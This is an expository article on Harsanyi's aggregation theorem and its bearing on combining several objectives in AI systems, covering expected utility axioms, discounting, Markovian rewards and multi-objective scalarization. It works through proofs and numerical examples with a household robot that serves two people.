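# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and the summing of utilities to combine objectives in AI systems

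## Utility over lotteries, rewards and discounting

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in decision theory and welfare economics that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It concerns the preferences that the members of a group, and the group as a whole, have over uncertain prospects. If all these preferences obey the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem bears on artificial intelligence because designers often build one machine to serve several people or goals, and they commonly combine the goals by scoring each one and adding the scores.

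Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagines a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob, and sees no reason to assume that the two are equally patient. Suppose the robot has time for one job each evening. It can cook dinner, which Bob wants, or do repairs, which Alice wants. Bob cares a great deal about tonight and little about next week, while Alice minds a delay much less. The robot has to act on a single ranking of its options, but Alice and Bob each have their own. Before the two rankings can be combined, each needs a precise form that covers uncertain and delayed outcomes.

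### Lotteries and the expected utility axioms

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The term covers any option whose probabilities the chooser knows or is willing to treat as known. If the robot attempts an ambitious curry, Bob might face a lottery with a 0.8 probability of a good dinner and a 0.2 probability of a burnt one. The expression pA + (1−p)B stands for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries.

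The expected utility axioms, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, are four conditions on a person's preferences over lotteries.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person finds at least one to be at least as good as the other. Bob can rank sandwiches against the risky curry, or else he finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. If Bob likes curry better than stew and stew better than soup, he likes curry better than soup.
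- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1−p)C is at least as good as pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any p above 0 and below 1. If Bob prefers curry to stew, he still prefers curry when a coin toss decides whether the robot cooks at all.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some probability p makes the person indifferent between B and pA + (1−p)C. Some chance of success makes the risky curry exactly as good, to Bob, as a sure plate of sandwiches.

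In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson lists a fifth axiom, under which only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, not the number of draws that produce them. Other presentations build this into the definition of a lottery.

Transitivity has the fewest critics. Someone who violates it will pay to trade C for A, then trade A for B and B for C. She ends up with C again and less money, and a trader could repeat the cycle forever. Completeness is more doubtful, because a person may have no judgement at all about options she has never imagined facing. This is different from indifference, which is a judgement that two options are equally good. Continuity seems too strong to people who say that no chance of winning £10 is worth any risk of death. But Stefánsson remarks that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note, which carries a small risk of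 death.

Most of the argument has been over independence, and it goes back to an example by the French economist Maurice Allais. In one version, people choose between £2,400 for certain and a draw from 34 tickets, of which 33 pay £2,500 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between two draws from 100 tickets, one in which 34 tickets pay £2,400 and one in which 33 pay £2,500. Many of the same people now choose the larger prize. But each option in the second choice is a 34% chance of the corresponding option in the first, so independence requires the same answer both times. Some theorists conclude that these people have made a mistake. Others include the disappointment of missing a sure £2,400 in the description of the outcome, which removes the conflict, and a third group gives up the axiom. The experiments show how people choose, but they don't settle whether a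 machine should choose the same way, and on that question the axioms still have many defenders.

### The representation theorem, and what it leaves open

A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

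With finitely many outcomes, one can build the function by hand. Bob's best outcome, the good curry, gets a utility of 1, and his worst, the burnt curry, gets 0. The utility of the sandwiches is the chance of success at which Bob would be indifferent between trying the curry and having the sandwiches. Suppose that chance is 0.75. If the curry succeeds with probability 0.8, its expected utility is 0.8, so he prefers to try it. If the probability is 0.7, he prefers the sandwiches.

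The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 40 and add 10, the good curry has a utility of 50, the sandwiches 40 and the burnt curry 10. The gamble with a 0.8 chance of good curry now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42, so Bob still prefers it to the sandwiches. At 0.7 its expected utility is 38, so he still chooses the sandwiches. Any transformation of the form a + bu with b positive preserves all of Bob's choices, but other transformations can change them. Squaring the original utilities leaves the outcomes in the same order but lowers the sandwiches to 0.5625, so the gamble at 0.7 now has the higher expected utility even though Bob prefers the sandwiches.

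So preferences determine a utility function up to a positive scale and a shift. Ratios of utility differences stay the same when the scale changes, so the step from sandwiches to good curry is one third of the step from burnt curry to sandwiches on either scale. The size of a unit and the position of zero are arbitrary. This is harmless as long as Bob is the only person in the calculation. But when his utilities are added to Alice's, multiplying his by 40 can change the total even though neither person's preferences have changed.

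### Decision processes and value functions

A robot makes many choices, and each one affects which choices come next. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, models this situation as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states (the condition of the house, for instance) and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function R(s,a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s, and a discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The value function is the expected discounted sum of rewards from a given state under a given policy. This sum is the current reward, plus the discount factor times the next reward,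 plus the square of the discount factor times the one after, and so on.

Pitis has an example about work and play whose numbers carry over to the house. Bob gets a reward of 0.5 for each dinner and has a discount factor of 0.5. Alice gets 0.3 for each evening of repairs and has a discount factor of 0.9. Neither gets anything from the other's job, and for the moment the house has only one state. Three plans then have these values:

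| Plan | Bob's value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|
| Cook every evening | 1 | 0 |
| Repair every evening | 0 | 3 |
| Cook tonight, repair every evening after | 0.5 | 2.7 |

Nobody has to add up an infinite series to get them. Value functions obey a recursion, which splits the value of a plan into what happens now and everything after:

V(s, a then P) = R(s,a) + g(s,a) V(next state, P)

Here "a then P" means taking action a now and following policy P from the next step on, and g(s,a) is the discount factor, which in this general form may depend on the state and the action. Alice's value V for endless repairs satisfies V = 0.3 + 0.9V, so V = 3. Cooking tonight and doing repairs every night after that gives her 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. When the next state is uncertain, the last term is an average over the possible next states. Suppose a night without repairs has a 0.1 chance of causing a burst pipe,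 and Alice's value from a flooded house is 1 instead of 3. The average is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and her value for cooking tonight falls to 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52.

The recursion for sums of rewards also follows from assumptions about preferences alone. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) treats a state together with a policy as an uncertain prospect and applies the expected utility axioms to lotteries over such prospects. The main further assumption is dynamic consistency, which means that today's preferences about tomorrow's choices agree with the preferences held tomorrow. With today's state s and action a fixed, V(s, a then P) ranks the possible later policies P from today's standpoint, and V(next state, P) ranks them from tomorrow's. By dynamic consistency the two rankings are the same, and since both functions represent them by expected utility,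 the functions can differ only by a shift and a positive scale. The shift is the reward R(s,a), and the scale is the discount factor g(s,a).

This argument allows g to vary, and even to be 1 or more at some steps, as long as the weight on the distant future eventually fades. Pitis gives the example of a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths, who can jump down a level but never climb back up. Some reasonable-looking utilities for the walker's routes fit the recursion, but no three-state process with a single constant discount factor below 1 can reproduce them. The usual constant factor is therefore an assumption beyond the axioms.

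### Two readings of a discount factor

A discount factor can express impatience or the chance that the process continues. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, mention both and add that discounting also makes learning more stable in practice. If Bob's 0.5 expresses impatience, a dinner tomorrow is worth half as much to him as the same dinner tonight. Now suppose that Alice is perfectly patient, but that each night there is a 0.1 chance that the robot breaks down for good. The chance that it is still working t evenings from now is 0.9 to the power t, so she should count a repair on that evening at 0.3 times that chance, and her total is again 3.

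The arithmetic is the same whether a discount factor represents impatience or the probability that the robot survives the night, but the difference matters when people share a robot. Alice and Bob can differ in impatience without either being wrong. If 0.5 and 0.9 were both estimates of the same robot's chance of survival, however, at least one would be wrong, and better information should bring them together. Bob's number could still be right if it represents the chance that his own stay in the house continues. A factor above 1 cannot be a probability.

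A constant factor also implies that the date of a choice doesn't affect the trade-off. Moghimi and colleagues compare $1 at some date with $1.10 a day later. Under a constant factor, a person makes the same choice whether that date is today or a year away. Under hyperbolic discounting, where a reward t days away might count for 1/(1+t), she takes the dollar if the date is today but waits for the extra ten cents if it is a year away, because the factor for one more day's delay is 1/2 at the start and rises to 10/11 by the tenth day. Once the year has passed, she will want to take the dollar instead. This change is a failure of dynamic consistency within a single person.

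### Markovian rewards and memory

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. A reward of 0.5 for every dinner is Markovian, but if the agent receives it only when there was no dinner in the past nine evenings, it is not Markovian unless the state includes the number of evenings since the last dinner.

The restriction is a real one. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, consider preferences over lotteries of whole histories, and point out that if these satisfy the expected utility axioms, a suitable reward always exists: after each step, pay the agent the change in the utility of its history so far. In general, though, whoever computes that reward must remember everything. For a Markovian reward they need one more axiom. Putting the same step t in front of two possible futures A and B must multiply the difference in utility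 between them by a factor that depends on t alone:

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = g(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Together with the other four axioms, this one implies that the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus g times the utility of the rest, with g restricted to values from 0 to 1. This is the same recursion as before, derived from a different starting point. A constant g below 1 gives ordinary discounting, g = 1 at every step gives an undiscounted sum of rewards, and g = 0 marks the end of an episode.

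Markovian rewards make the agent's task much easier because memory then brings no advantage. In an ordinary decision process with finitely many states and actions and a constant discount factor below 1, there is always an optimal policy that ignores history. Two histories that end in the same state leave the agent with the same possible futures and rewards, so whatever is best after one is best after the other. Pitis proves this more generally for any preferences that satisfy the axioms and have an optimal policy. The proof starts with an optimal policy that may use memory, and considers the rule it applies at the first step. Because the policy is optimal from every state, restarting it at the second step is at least as good as continuing with it. By dynamic consistency, applying the first step's rule twice and then carrying on with the restarted policy is at least as good, judged from the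 first step, as following the original policy. The same argument works for a third step and for any number after that. Since events far enough in the future make almost no difference, applying the first step's rule forever is also optimal.

It also follows that no Markovian reward on the given states can express a goal whose optimal policies all need memory. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1, with a penalty on the variance of the total. If the two random rewards are equally likely, always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1 every time. The second policy is better once the penalty exceeds 2 per unit of variance, and the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward.

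### Several utility functions, one machine

Utilities, rewards and discounting describe one objective at a time. An objective is any preference ordering that somebody wants the machine to take into account, and it need not belong to a person. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which states that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward can capture everything we mean by goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes this hypothesis among the field's dogmas, on the ground that a single number cannot represent goals that cannot be compared or have no common measure.

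The table of the three plans shows why it is difficult to choose a single function for the robot to maximise when there are several utility functions. Bob ranks cooking every evening first, while Alice ranks it last. Each column is a valid utility function, and Bob's could equally be written as 10, 0 and 5.

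## What Harsanyi's theorem says and how it is proved

To choose a plan, the robot needs one more column in the table of plans, with a single number for each plan. Harsanyi's theorem limits what that column can contain. Harsanyi published it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) as a result about citizens and social welfare, but the only information about citizens it uses is their preferences over lotteries.

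### The statement

Take a finite list of objectives, numbered 1 to n, and a set of lotteries that they all rank. The theorem has three premises.

- Each objective satisfies the expected utility axioms.
- The aggregate satisfies the expected utility axioms.
- Pareto indifference holds: if every objective is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the aggregate.

Write V_i(A) for the expected utility of lottery A according to objective i, and V(A) for its expected utility according to the aggregate. If the premises hold, there are constants c and w_1, ..., w_n such that, for every lottery A,

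V(A) = c + w_1 V_1(A) + w_2 V_2(A) + ... + w_n V_n(A)

None of the premises is about addition, but they assume that a lottery has the same probabilities for everyone. The constant c never affects a choice.

The weights are the same for every lottery. A lottery can be over combinations of states and policies, so Pitis concludes that the same weights apply in every state and under every policy. The robot can't count Bob double in the kitchen and Alice double in the garage. But if Bob's preferences change, the theorem gives a weighted sum for the new preferences and doesn't require the weights to stay the same. *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (Coulhon and Mongin, 1989) emphasises this point and proves a separate theorem in which one set of weights applies to all preferences. That theorem needs a stronger premise, that the aggregate's utility for an option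 depends only on the objectives' utility numbers for that option, regardless of the preferences those numbers represent.

### An example with two objectives

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on household utilities of 2, 3 and 3.7 for the three plans, judged from tonight. Then a neighbour offers to take the robot in return for a regular supply of meals and repairs, which is worth 0.5 to Bob and 1.5 to Alice.

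| Plan | Bob | Alice | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook every evening | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Repair every evening | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Cook tonight, repair every evening after | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Accept the neighbour's offer | 0.5 | 1.5 | ? |

The first three rows give three equations, c + w_B = 2, c + 3w_A = 3 and c + 0.5w_B + 2.7w_A = 3.7. Their only solution is c = 0, with a weight of 2 for Bob and 1 for Alice. Any two different lotteries over these three plans differ in expected utility for at least one of Bob and Alice, so Pareto indifference doesn't constrain the three household numbers, and any other three would also have had a solution.

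The neighbour's offer changes this. A coin toss between cooking every evening and repairing every evening has an expected utility of 0.5 for Bob and 1.5 for Alice, the same as the offer. Both are indifferent between the offer and the toss, so the household must be too. The toss is worth (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 to the household, so the missing entry is 2.5. The weights give the same answer, since 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 2.5. If Alice and Bob wrote 2.8 instead, because the offer leaves neither of them empty-handed, the household would prefer the offer to the toss although neither of them does, and no weights would fit the column.

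Bob's weight of 2 depends on the scale used for his utilities, so it does not by itself mean that he counts double. If his utilities were all multiplied by ten, his weight would be 0.2.

### Why the utilities add up

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, trace the sum to a comparison of two coin tosses. Their example uses fruit, but it works just as well with the house. Imagine an evening on which the robot could do dinner, repairs, both or neither, and suppose that Bob cares only about the dinner and Alice only about the repairs. One toss decides between both jobs and neither. The other decides between dinner alone and repairs alone. Bob has a half chance of dinner under either toss, and Alice has a half chance of repairs, so both are indifferent. By Pareto indifference the aggregate is indifferent as well, and since it evaluates a toss by expected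 utility,

½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(dinner) + ½V(repairs)

If we set V(neither) to 0, V(both) is V(dinner) plus V(repairs). The addition in the theorem is thus the same addition used to compute an expectation.

This argument assumes that any outcome for Bob can occur together with any outcome for Alice. Harsanyi's original proof relied on the same assumption without stating it, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit the philosopher Michael Resnik with noticing this in 1983. The assumption is false with one robot and one job per evening, but the theorem holds without it, as Border showed in *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985).

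### The general proof

Coulhon and Mongin's proof also does without the assumption. It has four steps.

The first step of the proof is to represent each lottery A as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities, (V_1(A), ..., V_n(A)). With two objectives, this is a point in the plane, and the neighbour's offer is at (0.5, 1.5). For each objective i, V_i of the mixture pA + (1−p)B is p times V_i(A) plus 1−p times V_i(B), so the point for the mixture lies on the line segment between the points for A and B. Any mixture of two lotteries is itself a lottery, so the set of points is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. For the household, the set is a triangle with corners at (1, 0), (0, 3) and (0.5, 2.7), and the offer is at the midpoint of one side.

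Step two uses Pareto indifference. If two lotteries have the same point, every objective gives them the same utility, so the aggregate must too. The aggregate's utility therefore depends only on the point, so V(A) = F(V_1(A), ..., V_n(A)) for some function F.

In step three the aggregate's own expected utility comes in. Let x be the point for A and y the point for B. Then

F(px + (1−p)y) = V(pA + (1−p)B) = pV(A) + (1−p)V(B) = pF(x) + (1−p)F(y)

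The first equation holds because the mixture of A and B corresponds to the point px + (1−p)y, and the second because the aggregate evaluates lotteries by their expected utility. So F's value at a weighted average of two points is the weighted average of its values at those points.

Step four is to show that such a function must be affine, meaning that it has the form c + w_1x_1 + ... + w_nx_n. Over a triangle, we can picture the value of F as a height above each point. The height changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so the heights form a flat sheet, and the heights at the three corners fix its position. A flat sheet has height c + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 at the point (x_1, x_2).

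For any number of objectives, let x_0 be a point in the interior of the set and define G(x) = F(x_0 + x) − F(x_0). This G is 0 at the origin and still respects mixtures, so G(tx) = tG(x) for any t between 0 and 1. The same rule lets us extend G to points outside the set. We shrink the point until it falls inside, evaluate G there and scale the result back up. Then G(x + y) = 2G(½x + ½y) = G(x) + G(y). A function with these two properties is linear, so it multiplies each coordinate by a constant and adds the results. The constants are the weights, and undoing the shift by x_0 gives c. If the points lie on a single line, or the set is otherwise flat in some direction, the argument works within that set. Weights still exist, but they are not unique.

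Lotteries matter here only because they make the set of points convex and make the aggregate respect mixtures. In *A note on affine aggregation*, De Meyer and Mongin (1995) state the result more generally, for any list of functions whose values form a convex set.

When there are finitely many outcomes, a shorter proof also gives a pair of lotteries on which a faulty aggregate violates Pareto indifference. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) adapts it from a 1992 proof by the economist Peter Hammond. The aggregate's utilities for all the outcomes form a vector. Subtracting the closest vector that is a weighted sum of the objectives' utilities plus a constant leaves a remainder r. This remainder is perpendicular to every objective's vector and to the constant vector, so its entries sum to zero. The first lottery gives every outcome the same probability, and the second adds e times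 r to those probabilities, where e is a small positive number. The new probabilities still sum to 1, and every objective has the same expected utility in both lotteries. But the aggregate's expected utility is higher in the second by e times the squared length of r, which violates Pareto indifference unless r is zero.

In the household example, only one kind of shift in probability leaves both Bob's and Alice's expected utilities unchanged. It takes some probability away from the neighbour's offer and splits it equally between cooking every evening and repairs every evening, or does the reverse. A household utility of 2.8 for the offer violates the theorem's condition because this shift would then change the household's expected utility without changing Bob's or Alice's.

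### The converse, and two senses of "consistent"

A weighted sum meets the premises whatever the weights. Suppose V = c + w_1V_1 + ... + w_nV_n. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so V evaluates each lottery by the expected utility of its outcomes, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem the aggregate satisfies the axioms. Pareto indifference also holds, because if A and B have equal utility on every objective, every term of the sum is equal for A and B, and so V(A) = V(B). Therefore, when the preferences of the individuals and the group satisfy the axioms, Pareto indifference holds if and only if the group's utility is a weighted sum of this form. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) state the result this way in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*.

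People who call adding utilities "consistent" with rational choice can mean either half of this equivalence. The converse, which is easy to prove, shows only that a weighted sum satisfies the premises. That gives a designer no reason to add utilities, because it doesn't rule out other methods. The argument for adding comes from the harder half, which shows that no other method satisfies the premises.

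Suppose the household multiplies Bob's and Alice's utilities instead of adding them. Cooking every evening then scores 1 × 0 = 0, repairs every evening score 0 × 3 = 0, and the neighbour's offer scores 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If the household scores the coin toss between cooking and repairs by averaging their products, the toss scores 0. The household then prefers the offer to the toss although Bob and Alice are both indifferent, which violates Pareto indifference. If it multiplies the expected utilities instead, the toss scores 0.75 and Pareto indifference holds, but the household prefers the toss to both of its outcomes, which violates independence. By the theorem, every rule that doesn't reduce to a weighted sum likewise violates at least one of the premises.

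Weighted sums also follow from the weaker assumption that a policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no available alternative is better for one objective without being worse for another. *A fungibility theorem* proves that, when one can mix policies, every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights. This doesn't require the aggregate to have preferences over lotteries, but the weights can differ from one choice to the next. If the household picked endless cooking from the first three plans on Monday and endless repairs from the same three on Tuesday, each pick would be Pareto optimal. But cooking maximises the weighted sum only if Bob's weight is at least 5.4 times Alice's, and repairs only if Alice's is at least 5/3 times Bob's. Harsanyi assumes that the aggregate satisfies the axioms, so the same weights must apply to all its choices.

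### The signs of the weights

Pareto indifference applies only when every objective is indifferent between two options, so it cannot prevent an aggregate from working against the objectives. Hänni points out that an aggregate whose utility is minus the sum of everyone's utilities still satisfies it. Pitis still prefers this version of the premise because it leaves room for deviant preferences. If everyone except a sociopath is indifferent between two options, the aggregate may rank them in the opposite order to the sociopath. Stronger conditions rule this out. Pivato collects them in a single theorem in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, which condenses results from a 1991 survey by the economist John Weymark.

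| Condition on the aggregate | Weights |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference: if every objective is indifferent between A and B, so is the aggregate | Positive, negative or zero |
| Pareto preference: if every objective finds A at least as good as B, so does the aggregate | Can all be positive or zero |
| Strong Pareto: Pareto preference holds, and if at least one of those objectives strictly prefers A, so does the aggregate | Can all be positive |

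The reason is easiest to see when one objective can change while the others stay fixed. The neighbour's offer and the plan to cook tonight and do repairs afterwards are both worth 0.5 to Bob, but Alice values the plan at 1.2 more than the offer. The household's utility for the plan minus its utility for the offer is therefore 1.2 times Alice's weight. If her weight were negative, the household would prefer the offer even though Alice prefers the plan and Bob is indifferent, which Pareto preference forbids. If her weight were zero, the household would be indifferent, which Pareto preference allows but strong Pareto doesn't.

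Coulhon and Mongin doubted that strong Pareto secures positive weights when the objectives cannot vary independently. Later work removed the doubt, and d'Aspremont and Mongin's *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* states that strong Pareto secures positive weights even in that case. Strong Pareto guarantees only that some valid set of weights is positive, and other valid sets may include negative ones. For example, if Alice's and Bob's utility functions were identical and the household's was twice Bob's, weights of 1 and 1 would represent the household's preferences, but so would 3 and −1.

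### When the weights are unique

With the utility functions held fixed, the weights are unique exactly when, for each objective, there are two lotteries that differ in expected utility for that objective but not for any other. This condition is known as independent prospects. For the pair above, the household's utilities are 3.7 and 2.5, a difference of 1.2, and Alice's utilities also differ by 1.2, so her weight is 1.2/1.2 = 1. Bob's weight comes from comparing the same plan with a lottery that has a 0.9 chance of endless repairs and a 0.1 chance of endless cooking. Both are worth 2.7 to Alice, while Bob values the plan at 0.5 and the lottery at 0.1. The household's utilities are 3.7 and 2.9, so Bob's weight is 0.8/0.4 = 2.

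Suppose that cooking every evening and repairing every evening are the only plans. Any change in the probabilities that benefits Bob then harms Alice in fixed proportion, so neither's utility can vary alone. The household utilities of 2 and 3 still fit c = 0 with weights of 2 for Bob and 1 for Alice. They also fit c = 2 with weights of 0 for Bob and 1/3 for Alice, and c = 3 with weights of −1 for Bob and 0 for Alice. Someone who sees the household choose only among lotteries over these two plans cannot tell whether it counts Bob heavily, ignores him or works against him. A designer who tries to infer weights from a narrow range of choices faces the same problem.

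Coulhon and Mongin show that one can always drop redundant objectives until the weights on the remaining ones are unique. But there is usually more than one way to do this, and they don't think the choice is harmless.

The weights are even less determinate if preferences are incomplete. Danan and colleagues represent an incomplete ordering by a set of utility functions, and count one option as at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees. Under Pareto preference, and with a technical condition on the sets, each of the aggregate's utility functions is a non-negative weighted sum of one function from each individual's set. The weights and the functions chosen can differ from one aggregate function to another. *Aggregation for general populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) also drops continuity and allows infinitely many individuals.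 Its conclusion is almost the same, except that utilities may be lists of numbers in which earlier entries take absolute priority over later ones.

### The impartial observer and Debreu's sums

Harsanyi's 1955 paper contains two other arguments for adding utilities. The better known one, which he first published in 1953, ranks options by what a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer if she had an equal chance of taking anyone's place, tastes included. Under each plan she has a half chance of being Bob and a half chance of being Alice, so the plan's expected utility to her is the average of what it is worth to be each of them. This gives Bob and Alice equal weights. But the observer must be able to put being Bob with a dinner and being Alice with a mended tap on a single scale. The aggregation theorem doesn't require that comparison, and it leaves the weights open. It also covers goals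 that belong to nobody, such as a limit on energy use, where there is no one whose place the observer could take.

His other argument does not use probabilities, and neither does a family of theorems that goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu. Their main premise is separability, which requires that when two options are equally good for some objectives, their ranking does not depend on how good they are for those objectives. With some further assumptions, separability implies that the aggregate can be represented by a sum m_1(V_1) + ... + m_n(V_n), where each m_i is an increasing function. The product that failed above can be represented this way if all utilities are positive, because multiplying numbers ranks options in the same order as adding their logarithms. The product is unobjectionable as a ranking of sure outcomes, and Harsanyi's theorem rules it out only because the objectives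 and the aggregate must also evaluate lotteries by expected utility. As Pitis puts it, if all the functions are expected utility representations, m has to be linear.

*Harsanyi's trick*, an essay that favours Debreu's route, objects that this conclusion is too strong for such modest premises. Its example is a holiday package scored for distance and for length. If a lottery's scores and value are the averages of its outcomes' scores and values, then value has to be a weighted sum of the scores. But one could just as well measure distance by the logarithm of kilometres, and value can't be a weighted sum of the scores on both scales.

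The arithmetic is right, but the theorem starts from preferences over lotteries, not from scores chosen by convention. Bob's 0.5 for the third plan means that the plan is exactly as good to him as an even chance between cooking every evening and repairs every evening. If distance is an objective that satisfies the axioms, its ranking of lotteries over near and far trips fixes its scale up to a unit and a zero, so kilometres and their logarithms belong to two different objectives. The essay's warning does apply to a designer who gives a taxi a safety score from 0 to 10 and then cites Harsanyi for adding it to a punctuality score. She would first have to check that a sure 5 is exactly as good for safety as an even chance of 0 or 10.

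### Objectives in place of people

For Harsanyi, the individuals were people, and Pareto indifference was an ethical principle that ruled out what he called "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". The proof does not depend on either interpretation. Pitis lets the individuals be a machine's several principals or one person's competing interests, and Hänni's possible applications include moral theories someone is unsure about and an AI agent acting for a group of humans.

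When the individuals are a machine's objectives, Pareto indifference means that nothing outside the list of objectives matters. Suppose the robot can do the repairs at noon or at midnight, and neither Alice nor Bob minds which. The robot must then be indifferent too, even if hammering at midnight wakes the whole street. One might say that a married couple ought to care about their neighbours, but a designer can simply add the neighbours' sleep to the list. Pareto indifference thus becomes a claim that the list is complete. One can test this claim by looking for two options that score the same on every listed objective and asking whether the difference between them matters.

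Each added objective also weakens the premise, because fewer pairs of lotteries then have equal expected utility on every objective. With three plans and two objectives, the premise already had no effect. If a designer keeps adding objectives until no such pair remains, any aggregate that satisfies the axioms can be written as a weighted sum, so the theorem no longer restricts her choice.

Negative weights also mean something different when the objectives aren't people's utilities. A negative weight on Bob's utility means that the household wants him to do badly. If the objective is a taxi's energy use, and higher use gets a higher score, a negative weight only corrects the direction of the scale. Strong Pareto is a natural requirement if the designer has already set every scale so that higher scores are better.

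The premise that each objective satisfies the expected utility axioms is also open to question, because a rule or a virtue may not imply any preferences over lotteries. Hänni doubts, for instance, that deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties, corresponds to a ranking of possible histories of the world. He also suspects that some wholes, probably including the human mind, have preferences that they don't hold on behalf of any part. Such an aggregate violates Pareto indifference, so a designer who wants one has to add the extra preference as a separate objective.

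## What a weighted sum cannot express

Some sensible-looking ways to combine objectives are not weighted sums, so each breaks one of Harsanyi's premises, as multiplying the utilities did. Three outcomes are enough to show this. An evening of cooking scores 1 for Bob and 0 for Alice, written (1, 0), and an evening of repairs scores (0, 1). The robot can also split the evening between a simple meal and one small repair, which scores (1/2, 1/2). These scores are utilities in the theorem's sense.

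Let L be a fair coin toss between cooking and repairs. Alice and Bob each have an expected score of 1/2 from L, so both are indifferent between L and the divided evening, and every weighted sum ties the two options. With equal weights, the sum also ties them with cooking for certain, which the household might consider worse because it leaves Alice with nothing. The household could instead judge each option by the lower of the two scores. For a lottery, it could either take the lower score in each outcome and then average, or average each person's scores and then take the lower average.

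| Option | Expected minimum | Minimum of the expected scores | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Repair | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Divide the evening | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| L (toss between cooking and repairs) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The expected minimum satisfies the expected utility axioms because it is the expectation of a number assigned to each outcome. But it violates Pareto indifference, because it ranks the divided evening above L even though Bob and Alice are both indifferent between the two.

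The minimum of the expected scores ties L with the divided evening, as Pareto indifference requires, but it violates independence. Cooking and repairs both score 0, so by independence, switching from cooking for certain to a coin flip between the two should not change the household's score. That coin flip is L, and switching to it raises the score from 0 to 1/2.

### The utility of an average and the average of a utility

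Each of these methods has a name in multi-objective reinforcement learning. The agent receives a list of rewards, one for each objective. Scalarization means using a utility function u to turn the list into a single number. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of when to apply u. Let G be the list of total discounted rewards from one run of a policy.

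- Expected scalarised returns: maximise the expectation of u(G).
- Scalarised expected returns: maximise u of the expectation of G.

A patient goes through a course of treatment once, so she should care about the expected utility of her own result. A company that processes thousands of videos a day gets close to the average power use, throughput and delay, so it can reasonably apply u to the averages. The two criteria coincide if u is a weighted sum. If u is the minimum, they are the two middle columns of the table. For any non-linear u, the first criterion violates Pareto indifference and the second violates independence, unless the ranking matches that of a weighted sum.

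Mertens and colleagues add a third possibility, applying u to the rewards at every step and adding up the results. They compare all three on a made-up problem in which three workers share three toxic jobs over a 30-day month. A worker's daily dose is the job's toxicity (70, 25 or 10) times one minus the worker's skill (0.75, 0.6 or 0.2), plus noise. The utility functions fall steeply around 25 units a day and 400 a month.

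The policy trained on daily utility mostly left people on the jobs that suited their skill. If the most skilled worker always does the most toxic job, she takes in about 17.5 units a day, below the daily threshold, but about 525 a month. The policy trained on the expected utility of each month's total rotated the workers and kept everyone near 400 units a month, but some days went above 25. The policy trained on the utility of average totals protected two workers and sacrificed the least skilled one. The experiment used a different learning algorithm for each criterion and only three random seeds, so it illustrates the difference between the criteria but doesn't measure it.

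Economists describe the same choice as one between judging before the fact (ex ante), by what each person can expect, and judging after the fact (ex post), by what each person gets. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, show that repetition adds a further choice. In their example a controller has to assign an unpleasant task twice. Whoever does it alone bears a cost of 10, and if two agents split it, each bears 8. The controller wants to minimise the larger cost, but it can compare costs in each round or over both rounds together, and before or after the fact. Working out the four criteria gives these costs:

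| Policy | Each round, before the fact | Each round, after the fact | Both rounds, before the fact | Both rounds, after the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the task both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| One agent first, then the other | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin in each round | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Toss once to decide who goes first | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
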